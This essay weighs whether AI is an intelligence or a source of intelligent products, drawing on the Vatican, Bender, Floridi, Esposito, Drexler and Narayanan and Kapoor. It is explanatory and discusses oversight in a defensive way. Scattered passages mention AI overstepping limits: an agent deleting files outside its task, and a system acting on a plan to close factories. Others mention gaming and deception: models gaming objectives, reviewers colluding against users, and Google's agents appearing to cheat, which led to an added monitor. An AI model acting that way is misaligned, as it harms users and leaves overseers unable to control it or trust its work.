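# Treating AI as a source of intelligent products rather than as intelligence itself: what follows for oversight, dependence and skill

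## The difference between an AI system and what it produces

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that turns inputs, such as a written request, into outputs, such as text, images or actions on a computer. Some outputs are finished work, such as a working program, a report on a company or a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Until recently, only skilled people could produce such work, and it took intelligence to do so. The product view is that people should treat AI as a source of intelligent products, not as an intelligence. Its opponents argue that a system able to do the work must have the intelligence it requires. The disagreement affects how people check what AI produces and which of their own skills they need to keep.

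### Two examples

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm asks an AI system for a program that goes through the firm's invoices and flags any that a supplier has sent twice. An hour later the bookkeeper has a program that works. In another office, an investor who is thinking of buying a furniture maker asks for a valuation, and receives a report with a spreadsheet and an estimate of what the company is worth. In everyday speech "the AI" did both jobs. The phrase lumps together several things:

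| | The program | The valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A trained language model | Possibly the same language model |
| Software around it | A coding tool that can open files and run code | A research tool with web search, a spreadsheet and the company's accounts |
| Process | Reading sample invoices, writing code, running it, fixing errors | Reading accounts, picking comparable firms, forecasting, recalculating |
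| Product | The working program | The report and its spreadsheet |
| User | The bookkeeper, who will run it every month | The investor, who will decide whether to buy and at what price |

The distinction between the top two rows matters legally, and Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) try to define it for regulators in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside and whatever connects the parts. The standing instructions that a company writes for its chatbot belong to the system, as does any database the chatbot draws on. The bookkeeper's request belongs to neither, because it is data passing through. In a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, a court convicted the developers of producing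 obscene material. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because other components of the system had drawn out the behaviour.

Sun and colleagues also attribute the ability to act to the system. A game-playing model outputs probabilities for possible moves, and the software around it makes the move. The investor could therefore get a much worse report from the same model if the research tool had no access to the company's accounts, so the quality of a product is a poor guide to the quality of the model alone.

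### From predicting words to doing jobs

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines language models in AI research as machine-learning systems "optimised to predict the next word in a sequence". Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the procedure in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review. In training, the model receives a passage with the last word missing and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the missing word. If a sentence says that a professor gave a student a lower grade than he…, a model trained on enough text will rate "deserved" as likely to come next and "grapes" as very unlikely. To write something new, software picks one of the probable words, adds it to the passage and feeds the longer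 passage back into the model, repeating this until the text is complete.

Developers then train the model further on conversation, following instructions and how programs fit together. In part of this training, human workers choose the best of several responses, and developers use their choices in the next round. So "it only predicts the next word" is a fair description of the first stage of training and of how the model produces text, but we can't judge from it whether the text will be any good.

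One pass of this kind can produce a short program. Longer work goes wrong more easily, because its parts depend on one another and a mistake in one spreads to the rest. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 systems, contrasts the single pass with a loop in which the system adjusts its next step in response to what it observes. An agent is a system that works this way towards a goal, acting on its surroundings as it goes.

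In the bookkeeper's case, the loop might run like this. The system writes a first version and runs it on last year's invoices. The run fails because one supplier puts the day before the month. The error message goes back into the model's input, and the model outputs a correction. The second run finishes but flags every rent invoice, since they all show the same amount. That result goes back in too, and the third version compares invoice numbers as well as amounts. The system stops when its tests pass. Wang and colleagues write the choice of each action as *a* = π(*T*, *R*, *f*), where *T* is the task, *R* the current state of the work, *f* the feedback from the last check and π the rule for choosing. In a single pass, the system has only the task to work from. The model supplies the text and code, but the software around it has to arrange for tracking the work, choosing the next step and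 determining when to stop.

The valuation can go through the same loop, but with much poorer feedback, because a spreadsheet shows an error when a formula is broken but not when a sales forecast is too optimistic. Wang and colleagues note more generally that the loop allows targeted repair only when observations reveal a fault that the available actions can fix. In both cases, the user may see little of the process. The bookkeeper, for example, receives the third version of the program and may never hear about the rent invoices.

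By December 2026 such systems can do a great deal. The software developer Willison (2026) reports in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, can build software that a person can imagine and clearly describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked the same model to launch a business and got a plan, based on the public agendas of 201 local governments, that would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares current models on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in eleven domains, including finance. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met its standard for employees.

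### Two senses of intelligence

Whether any of this amounts to intelligence depends partly on how the word is defined. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's summary of some 70 definitions: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet finds two ideas in it. The first is skill at tasks, which Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had in mind in 1968 when he described AI as the science of getting machines to do what would require intelligence in humans. The second is the ability to learn new skills, including those for tasks that nobody prepared the machine for.

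In people, skill and intelligence go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is useful for much else. But a chess program can play well because its programmers built the skill into it. Chollet concludes that a machine's skill at a task is no evidence of intelligence, unless the task is itself one of learning many new things.

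Both senses cause problems when used as tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a definition by performance risks being so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while one by learning risks being so tight that it measures aptitude at one kind of puzzle. These puzzles are Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which are easy for people and hard to pass by memory or brute force. Chollet has since called the first set very simple. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Chollet wrote that a system that passes it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to cope with the unfamiliar, but that passing reveals rather little about how much it has.

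Anyone who denies that AI systems are intelligent therefore has to say what they mean by intelligence. If they mean skill at tasks, the bookkeeper's program is a counterexample. If they mean the ability to learn, even the researcher who built a test to screen out memorised skill accepts that a machine can have some of that ability.

### Three readings of the product view

People arrive at the product view from quite different starting points, and "AI is a source of intelligent products" can carry three separate claims.

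Some people mean that the system has no intelligence at all. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, credits AI with "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, with a body, relationships and a moral life, whereas engineers call a machine intelligent if it gives suitable responses, however it arrives at them. A secular essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2024) calls attributing thought to programs "a category mistake" that no amount of computing power could correct. Both rely on a richer idea of intelligence than skill or learning, so benchmark results can't refute these views, but neither view helps predict how good the next valuation will be.

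The Vatican says that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated, and warns them against depending on it too heavily for decisions. For the investor, this means that the report's confident tone is no reason to trust the estimate, and that a person still has to vouch for it.

Others would say that there may be plenty of intelligence but no single intelligent being. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review describes scholars who class AI systems as cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, through which people draw on what many others have worked out. A stock market, for example, prices a company by pooling what thousands of traders know, but the market is not itself a person. On this view, the furniture maker's valuation pools the written work of many analysts. The comparison rules out an individual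 intelligence but leaves open how much intelligence the whole arrangement contains.

Here the sensible course is to organise the work as one would in an office. The investor could have one run of the system draft the valuation, a second challenge its assumptions and a third check the sums, then decide which person signs it. But Wang and colleagues caution that a model acting as judge may add little independent evidence when it shares the blind spots of the model it judges. The reading also affects the law. Mitchell points out that people who see AI as a new technological tool might regulate its uses as they do medical devices or cars, while people who see an agent that could go "rogue" will want stricter measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training.

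The remaining claim is practical: people do best to attend to an AI system's products, whatever the system itself is. In *Judge AI by Outputs, not Mechanism*, Miessler urges readers to stop spending effort on whether AI understands and to judge its capabilities by its outputs. Miessler also takes those outputs as proof of intelligence, so this version of the advice is not neutral about what the system is. People can check the products without taking a view on that question. The bookkeeper would hold back some invoices with known duplicates and see whether the program finds them, and the investor would trace each figure in the report to the accounts. These checks cover only the product, so they could miss that an agent deleted old files outside its task while delivering a flawless program.

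The three pieces of advice can lead to different decisions. Suppose the bookkeeper has had nine good programs from the system and wonders whether to check the tenth less closely. Someone who finds no intelligence in the system should treat this record like that of any instrument, as evidence only about the range of jobs it covers. Someone who sees an organised resource should credit the record to the model, software and checks together, so a change to any of them makes the record weaker evidence. Someone who thinks only the products matter should mostly compare what a missed duplicate would cost the firm with the cost of a test that would catch it.

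### AI as a product of human intelligence

The Vatican also concludes that people should see AI as a product of human intelligence and not as an artificial form of it, which sounds like the product view but is a different claim. The Vatican means that people made the AI system, whereas the product view concerns what the system makes, such as a program or a valuation. Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* offers a secular version of the Vatican's claim, arguing that modern AI is powerful because it presupposes human intelligence and extends structures already present in human thought and language.

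That could be entirely true without changing the three readings. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, shows how human intelligence can go into a tool that has none. Someone making toast over a fire has to watch the bread and keep adjusting it. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from the heat for the right time, and whatever thought it took to work that out is now built into the machine's shape. A rabbit-shaped chocolate mould likewise contains what a carver would have to know about rabbits. But these examples do not show that everything people make is like a toaster. Grace contrasts flexible intelligence, which can deal with a problem as it comes up, with an inflexible device that happens to suit a problem someone foresaw. The system that ran into a supplier's unusual dates and rewrote its own code was dealing with a problem as it came up, so the toaster is a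 poor model for it, whatever one calls the ability.

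## The view that AI produces intelligent work without being intelligent

People who deny that AI systems are intelligent can still think well of their work. In *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican accepts that AI can generate text and images with skill that often matches or surpasses people's, and that it can provide solutions its programmers did not foresee. If an AI system produced a good valuation of the furniture maker, that would therefore not count against this position, which rests on a view of what intelligence is and how machines do the work.

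### Intelligence as a faculty of the whole person

The Vatican starts from the aim that the computer scientist John McCarthy set for AI in the 1950s, which was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Alan Turing's test also judges behaviour, since a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The Vatican objects that "behaviour" here means only performing specific intellectual tasks, and leaves out emotion, creativity and any moral or religious sense.

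The Vatican bases its own account of intelligence on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who described two ways in which one intelligence works. Reason (*ratio*) is the process of reaching a judgement through inquiry and argument. Intellect (*intellectus*) is the inward grasp that something is true, and in the Vatican's account it comes before argument and grounds it. Both belong to a person who has a body and grows up among other people. The Vatican's examples include an artisan who discerns a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right thing to say. People also learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. An AI system learns from data that include records of such experiences, and the Vatican considers this fundamentally different from living through them.

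The Vatican concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence and not "an artificial form" of it. Read strictly, this means only that AI is not *human* intelligence in artificial form, which leaves open whether it is some other kind. Elsewhere the Vatican goes further, denying that AI can think and quoting Pope Francis's warning that the word "intelligence" can mislead. It also objects on moral grounds to defining intelligence functionally, as the ability to complete tasks. That definition may lead people to value one another by the work they can do, whereas the Vatican holds that an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else.

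The Vatican's argument works only if intelligence is indivisible, so that something without a body or a conscience cannot have part of it. A critic could agree that all these things belong to a full human life and still ask why finding a mistake in a forecast should require them. Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review lists gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and help with long-standing problems in mathematics and biology among AI's recent achievements. Mitchell adds that appearing to understand language is not the same as understanding it as humans do. But a system that does not understand as humans do might still understand in some other way. The Vatican's argument better supports the claim that an AI system is not a person than the claim that it has no intelligence of any kind.

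### Why readers see a mind behind the text

A secular sceptic can set aside the nature of the person and ask why anyone thought these machines were intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) partly blames the name, which McCarthy and three colleagues coined in a funding proposal. Bender says it was a marketing term from the start, chosen to group diverse projects together and distance them from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The label now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. A single technology that did all of this would seem to learn as flexibly as a person, but Bender argues that these are separate systems, each built for its purpose, and that "artificial intelligence" names no coherent set of technologies.

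Chatbots add to the impression of intelligence because of how people read. Bender explains that to work out what a writer meant by choosing certain words, readers consider what the writer knows and what the two of them have in common. This involves imagining a mind behind the text, and people do it by reflex even when a program produced the text.

Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, ELIZA, followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", the program swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to ask what made the user think so. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program did not understand its users. But his secretary asked for privacy while using it, and psychologists discussed using it to widen access to therapy. Modern language models draw on patterns in vast amounts of text instead of hand-written rules, but Bender holds that they too manipulate only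 the form of language.

This gives the investor another reason to discount the valuation's confident tone, but it gives the bookkeeper much less reason to doubt a program that finds duplicate invoices, because nobody has to imagine a mind to count them. A loose label also doesn't determine what any one system can do. The word "vehicle" covers bicycles and container ships, but that has no bearing on whether a particular ship floats. Bender's description of separate, purpose-built systems also fits chess programs better than it fits current language models, since the same model may write both the bookkeeper's program and the investor's report.

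Bender answers part of this by arguing that a model's scores on a limited set of test questions don't support developers' claims about its "capabilities" unless someone can explain how the system produces its answers. That is a fair demand for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the system lacks reasoning.

Bender would probably not accept the phrase "intelligent products" either. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object even to saying that AI makes "mistakes" or answers questions, and use the term "probabilistic automation systems" instead.

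The sociologist Elena Esposito agrees that readers supply the meaning, but thinks the process is valuable. *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (Esposito, 2025) draws on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication succeeds when each participant uses what someone has said or written to produce thoughts of their own. Readers of an article do this without access to its author's mind. An algorithm can therefore be a partner in communication if people can make useful information out of its output. The usual account would exclude a program with nothing in mind, because it requires the receiver to end up with some of what the sender had in mind. Esposito thinks users credit the algorithm with intelligence because, until recently, only intelligent people gave replies tailored to a question.

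On this account, the report could lead the investor to a useful thought about the furniture maker's debts even if the program that produced it had no thoughts. But if communication does not require understanding, we cannot tell from successful communication whether a program understands. Esposito's evidence that programs do not understand has to come from how they work.

### How a machine can replace thought

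Esposito's main example is translation. Programs translated badly when programmers tried to teach them the grammar and rules of each language. They improved when programmers had them look for regularities in huge collections of multilingual text, and they now translate from Chinese although neither the programs nor their programmers know Chinese. People supply the human intelligence by producing the training data, tuning the program's behaviour and providing the feedback that directs it. Esposito sees the programs' difference from human thinking as the reason they succeed, not as a defect.

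Grace, whose examples of a toaster and a chocolate mould show how a tool can do the job of thought without thinking, also offers an economic explanation of why this happens so often. People use thought when the alternatives would use more resources. Someone could make toast without paying attention by leaving many slices at different distances from the fire and eating the one that turns out well, but this would waste a lot of bread. When the same problem keeps coming up, paying once for a device that solves it becomes worthwhile. Such a device tends to replace thought with whatever is cheap at the time. For example, a person cleaning an oven identifies the different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven uses very high heat instead.

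Grace limits this expectation to tasks that people automate before they have computers that can act very much like brains. With such computers, the cheapest replacement for human thought might be something that also thinks. The kitchen examples therefore show that automation can work without thought, but they don't settle whether a language model thinks.

A defender of the toaster comparison could answer that training is mould-making on an enormous scale, with a developer paying once to press the patterns of human writing into a model. Repairing the invoice program would then seem less impressive, since programmers have dealt with badly formatted dates for decades and written a great deal about them. Outside observers find it hard to tell how much of a job was new to the system, which is the difficulty behind Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn.

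The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale, points out that a visitor who finds clean dishes can't tell whether a person or a dishwasher cleaned them (Floridi, Schismenos and Perperidis, 2025). The outcome is the same, and Floridi holds that we can't infer anything from it about the process or about what kind of thing carried it out.

Floridi then imagines a machine assembling a jigsaw of a million pieces on a transparent screen. An onlooker sees a famous painting take shape and assumes that whoever is placing the pieces knows which blue ones are sky. From the other side, where the machine works, all the pieces are white, and it fits them together by shape alone, through millions of small computations. Floridi calls this working by syntax (the rules for combining elements) rather than semantics (what the elements stand for). He follows the philosopher John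 Searle, who argued that computers have only syntax.

The jigsaw shows how an onlooker could be wrong, but Floridi has stipulated that the pieces are white, and the two sides dispute whether they are white for a language model. And if we can't tell from clean dishes how someone washed them, we can't tell that the process was thoughtless either, so Floridi needs separate evidence about the process.

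Some of Floridi's earlier evidence is now out of date. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) described how ChatGPT failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, but noted that such errors tend to disappear soon after someone reports them. The argument from syntax remains, and it depends on whether enough syntax could ever amount to understanding.

### Acting without understanding

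The 2023 editorial also contains Floridi's best-known claim, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." Floridi means that people have built things that can act successfully without understanding anything. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT could improve its replies because its developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to rewards. Floridi regards this as a form of agency that no earlier culture had encountered.

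Whether AI can have agency without intelligence depends largely on what "intelligence" means. In the second sense Chollet identified, intelligence is the ability to learn new skills, so a system that learns to act better already has a little of it. Floridi can keep agency and intelligence apart only by also requiring intelligence to include a grasp of meaning.

Other critics question the word "agency". Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature, including Floridi's editorial, assumes that artificial systems can act and does not examine how that is possible. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* takes almost the reverse of Floridi's position. It disputes that the systems lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents. It would call something an agent only if a choice can be "up to" it, as it is up to an investor whether to buy. *Agency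 in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, raises a different problem by treating agency as central to the development of intelligence, in machines as well as in nature. If that is right, developers who build better agents may end up building intelligence too, and Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence might not last.

The bookkeeper's coding tool pursues a goal over many steps and changes files, whichever side is right about its inner life. Esposito considers fears that machines will rebel and follow their own desires groundless, because machines have no desires. But Esposito also warns that a system asked to reduce workplace injuries drastically might suggest closing every factory for good. If a system had permission to carry out such suggestions, it could do great damage without having any desires. Someone who denies that AI is intelligent therefore has as much reason as anyone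 to limit what an agent may do.

### Who answers for the work

The Catholic Church treats AI as a question about society as well as about the mind. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which addressed the condition of industrial workers. According to the introduction to Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo applies principles of Catholic social teaching, such as human dignity and the common good, to the ethics of AI, the future of work, the integrity of truth and a growing culture of power.

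In *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican calls AI "a tool, not a person", but it denies that scientific and technical work is neutral. It says that technological products reflect the worldview of the people who develop, own, use and regulate them, and that the means people choose matter morally as well as the ends. If the valuation tool counts the furniture maker's staff only as a cost, its developers have taken a position on what makes a company worth having before the investor uses it.

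Responsibility therefore can't rest with the user alone. The Vatican holds that only people are moral agents, and wants someone to be accountable at each stage where AI contributes to a decision. It insists that decisions about a patient's treatment stay with a person. It also concedes two problems that a hammer doesn't present: people may be unable to reconstruct how a system reached its result, and they may lose some control as systems learn more independently.

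Bender draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum to explain how responsibility gets lost in practice. Many people contribute to a system, software licences deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and the computer is easy to blame. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to avoid corruption. Bender argues that officials can automate these decisions if they are fully mechanical, but thinks it far more likely that they take judgement, in which case the officials are shirking a duty that voters gave them.

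Blame can also fall on someone with little power over the outcome. Bender cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for people such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, who takes the blame and so protects the company that built the car. The bookkeeper could be in the same position if the firm's software supplier disclaimed every fault. Floridi argues that the few companies that dominate AI answer only to markets and face too little competition to behave better.

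Someone who thinks that AI systems are highly intelligent could still accept this advice, provided they agree that the systems cannot yet bear responsibility themselves. A law firm is responsible for the work of its junior lawyers, and nobody infers from this that junior lawyers are unintelligent.

The sceptics disagree about everyday use. Floridi wants students to work with the software by checking ChatGPT's summary of *The Divine Comedy*, correcting it, and learning in the process that scholars dispute the poem's genre. He thinks people really know a subject when they can correct and improve an encyclopedia entry on it and decide whether it should be written at all. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture to humanities scholars, Bender (2026) urges them to be sceptical consumers and to resist any calls to use "AI" in teaching and scholarship. The Vatican is closer to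 Floridi and allows prudent use within a relationship between teacher and student, as long as people are open about it. Esposito thinks communication with algorithms needs its own controls and criteria, most of which do not exist yet, and mentions labels for AI-generated images as one attempt.

Bender also repeats Weizenbaum's 1976 rule that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody knows how to make computers wise. Under that rule, the investor could have a program total the furniture maker's accounts but would have to decide personally whether the company is worth buying.

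## The view that AI is a resource to organise, not a being to deal with

The sceptics argue that people should stay in charge of AI because it is not intelligent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, largely agrees that people should stay in charge, but he expects AI to outdo them at almost any task. He sees intelligence as a resource that a society can have in enormous amounts without anyone in particular having it.

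### From intelligence to services

Drexler's argument starts from the two meanings of "intelligent". In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, an essay in his newsletter, AI Prospects, he observes that people call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults intelligent for what they can do. Even in people, one can exist without the other, since someone with amnesia may keep great expertise but learn nothing new. Chollet drew nearly the same distinction in order to measure intelligence, while Drexler draws it because learning and ability are usually separate in machines, which makes the machines easier to control.

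Developers typically train a model, test it and then release it with its parameters fixed, so the test results should still apply a month later. Developers can also filter what goes into the next round of training and draw on the experience of many copies at once.

A tool's behaviour can still change while its parameters stay fixed. The bookkeeper's coding tool changed its behaviour within the hour, after its first run failed. An agent that keeps notes from one job to the next could drift further, into behaviour that nobody tested.

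One model can run as millions of copies, and it can pass parts of a job to other models. Engineers can also join a vision model to a language model or to a vehicle's controller. Drexler sees plenty of intelligence in these systems but no distinct entity. If ten thousand firms ran the bookkeeper's tool on the same afternoon, it would be hard to say whether they were using one AI or ten thousand, and they would have no reason to care.

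Many people expect a sufficiently clever system to want to survive. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, also in AI Prospects, traces that expectation to biology. Every intelligence people had met before AI came from evolution, in which creatures that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants. Developers instead select models for how well they do tasks, so a model can reason about self-preservation without being organised around it.

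Drexler accepts part of a standard worry in AI safety known as instrumental convergence. He agrees that a system with an unbounded goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, whatever the goal was. But he argues that this incentive comes from the unbounded goal, not from high ability. A job with a deadline and a budget gives a system little use for extra resources, because doing it well includes using fewer of them. He still counts systems that game their objectives, or deceive people about them, among the real risks, and regards them as problems for engineering and governance.

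Together, these steps lead to the proposal that Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. General intelligence would take the form of a growing stock of services that eventually covers nearly every task, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a future Google Translate that might handle hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns but would still be a translation app.

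Translation fits this view well because each job ends once the text is translated. Running a company has no such endpoint, so somebody would have to divide the work into tasks that have one.

The report also describes runaway self-improvement differently from the usual story, in which an AI rewrites itself. Drexler treats AI research as a collection of tasks that AI systems increasingly perform, so progress could become very fast without any system modifying itself. He devotes a chapter to the risks of AI services, including the risk that they could help someone build a dangerous agent.

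### Separate roles for planning, judging and acting

In 2023 Drexler described how people might apply such services to large undertakings, and called the arrangement an open agency. "Agency" here means something like a government agency, with departments that do different jobs. He contrasts it with a single agent that does everything:

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Lie inside the agent | People give them as prompts to several models |
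| Plans | May be unreadable, and in effect secret | Models write out alternatives, and people discard most of them |
| Actions | The agent carries out its own plan | Different systems do bounded pieces of work |
| Control | People confront a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors report on results, and people revise the plan |

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm, pleased with its duplicate checker, now wants software that pays its suppliers. The owner could give one agent the bank login and tell it to handle payments. To run the job as an open agency instead, the owner would start with a brief: pay correct invoices on time, never pay twice, keep proper records, and finish within two weeks for no more than £2,000.

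Three models each produce a plan for paying invoices. In the first, the software pays every approved invoice automatically. In the second, it prepares a weekly batch for a person to release. The third is to buy an existing package. Other systems then check the plans for faults. One, instructed to look for ways to steal, finds that under the automatic plan anyone who can alter the bank details on an invoice can collect the money. Another, instructed to look at costs, finds that the package would exceed the budget in its second year. The owner chooses the weekly batch.

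A coding agent now builds it, with a copy of the firm's records but no access to the bank. Another system writes tests from the owner's brief without seeing the code, so it is less likely to repeat the coding agent's misreadings. A month after the launch, a monitoring program compares the payments with the bank statements, and the owner decides what to change.

The arrangement limits damage whatever people think of the models. If the coding agent deletes files, it deletes only copies. The owner sees what a plan involves before committing any money, and can reject a plan that is poorly explained. Drexler adds that people already organise ambitious projects this way, and reached the Moon although no one person understood all of what was involved. He accepts that a single agent may work better for narrow jobs that need fast decisions, such as driving a car.

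The reviewers are the weak point in Drexler's proposal. He expects competing roles, different training and limited communication to prevent the systems from colluding against their users. But reviewers that are all copies of one model may miss the same flaw without colluding, as Wang and colleagues warned about models that judge other models. Drexler also says that the roles need not go to different systems, and that a single very capable model could fill them all. The theory can therefore accommodate the fact that one language model now translates, writes code and values companies, although the services described in 2019 sounded like separate specialists. But it also means that users must arrange for themselves the diversity that Drexler relies on.

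All this is a lot of procedure for a small firm. Drexler maintains that merging the roles wouldn't really make large projects simpler, but a small-firm owner in a hurry may well give an AI system the bank login. This is one reason opponents expect tools to turn into agents. Drexler doesn't rule that out. His 2019 report presents the services model as both a description of AI development and a recommendation, and the recommendation would be unnecessary if nobody could build the alternative. Keep The Future Human, a policy essay that calls for developers to stop short of superintelligence, also recommends composite systems whose parts people can monitor.

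### How quickly a normal technology spreads

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the idea of AI as a being, but they are more interested in how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to treating AI as "a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant. They offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Drexler uses the word "superintelligence" freely, but in their paper's outline Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of it incoherent.

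Their larger disagreement with Drexler is about how quickly AI will affect the economy. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that a new capability has economic effects only after companies have built products around it, changed how their staff work and dealt with regulation. Drexler expects AI to get round many of these obstacles by breaking jobs into suitable parts, replacing whole processes or bypassing inflexible organisations. If he is right, the small firm may find that its competitors have stopped requiring approval for payments while it is still working out who should give it, a question it would have years to settle on Kapoor and Narayanan's view.

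Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson that the slow spread of technology does not protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can use a new hacking tool without having to retrain staff. Thompson thinks that risks which surprise even the developers make AI abnormal and justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences across society, because restrictions on AI companies depend on a single chokepoint that others can get round within months.

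In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) correct readers who take "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself. Drexler would not see self-improving AI as a discontinuity, only as machines taking over more research tasks. Narayanan doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and he ends with a vision of people and AI as a "co-superintelligence".

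In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society. They call advanced AI transformative and institutional reform urgent, but still expect the pace of human and organisational change to matter more than progress in AI capabilities.

### Other people's knowledge and the structure of language

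Drexler describes a pool of abilities, whereas the political scientist Henry Farrell, with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, described a pool of other people's knowledge in a 2025 *Science* article, "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies". The article makes the comparison with markets and bureaucracies that Mitchell's essay describes.

Drexler's picture would have the investor ask who reviewed the furniture maker's valuation report and whether the reviewer was independent. Farrell and colleagues' picture suggests asking whose knowledge went into the report and what the summary left out. If most published analysts share a mistaken belief about furniture companies, a second model trained on the same writing will probably repeat it, however carefully the investor separates the roles.

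Contraptions' *Commodity Intelligence* extends the market comparison by likening language models to funds that hold coal, gold and potatoes. It argues that models mostly contain knowledge many people have already absorbed, so the "general" in general intelligence should mean generally available. Buyers of a commodity still have to make something particular out of it. Its author trained a chatbot on his own old writing and found it dull, because the underlying model kept engaging with subjects he knew and cared nothing about, so he had to add filters based on his own ignorance and indifference.

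The philosopher Harald Wiltsche and Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, try to explain why a store of human writing should yield intelligent work. They draw on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, and especially on Edmund Husserl. In *Language, maths, and code extend the human mind out into the world*, they describe someone walking around a car. Its colours and contours shift with every step, but the person sees one car throughout. When the person notices a scratch and stops, they grasp the car as a thing with properties, such as being red, smooth and damaged. Perception supplies that structure, which language can then express.

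In an article Microsoft published about their paper, *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence in Natural Intelligence*, Archer and Wiltsche say that language has accumulated such structures and that models learn how they relate. On their account, the systems therefore have genuine intelligence, which began with people and now operates outside them. This also explains why models state falsehoods fluently. A model extends patterns in text and, unlike a person who calls a car undamaged, cannot walk round the car and be corrected. Archer and Wiltsche conclude that builders have to make models behave in a trustworthy way and cannot share responsibility for this with a model.

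Archer and Wiltsche also make a riskier claim, that models cannot produce genuinely new relations between concepts, however large they become. Mathematical results from 2026 make that hard to maintain. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, describes a geometry proof that researchers developed with Google's Gemini. They took the system's solutions to easier problems, picked out statements worth generalising and prompted it again, and they credit it with innovation as well as retrieval. In another case, OpenAI solved a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Contraptions replies that mathematicians had already spent 80 years making the area familiar. That is fair as history, but human mathematicians also build on earlier work. The rest of Archer and Wiltsche's account can stand without this claim, because models may have started from human thought and still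 produce ideas that no person has had.

### Someone has to direct the work

Despite their differences, these accounts give people similar duties. Somebody has to decide what is worth commissioning, set its limits, keep the system that proposes separate from the one that checks, and make the final choice. The view gives no reason to think that people will be good at any of this, yet a pool of services is useful only to someone who can direct it.

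In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues, noted that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines". Google gave the agents specialised roles, and added one to watch for cheating after agents in an earlier run appeared to cheat. The case supports Drexler's confidence in organisation, although it also suggests that a bounded task does not by itself stop agents from cheating. The owner of a small firm could not have written such a prompt, and outsiders can't tell how much of the achievement is due to the people who did, because Google has not released the prompt, the code or the logs.

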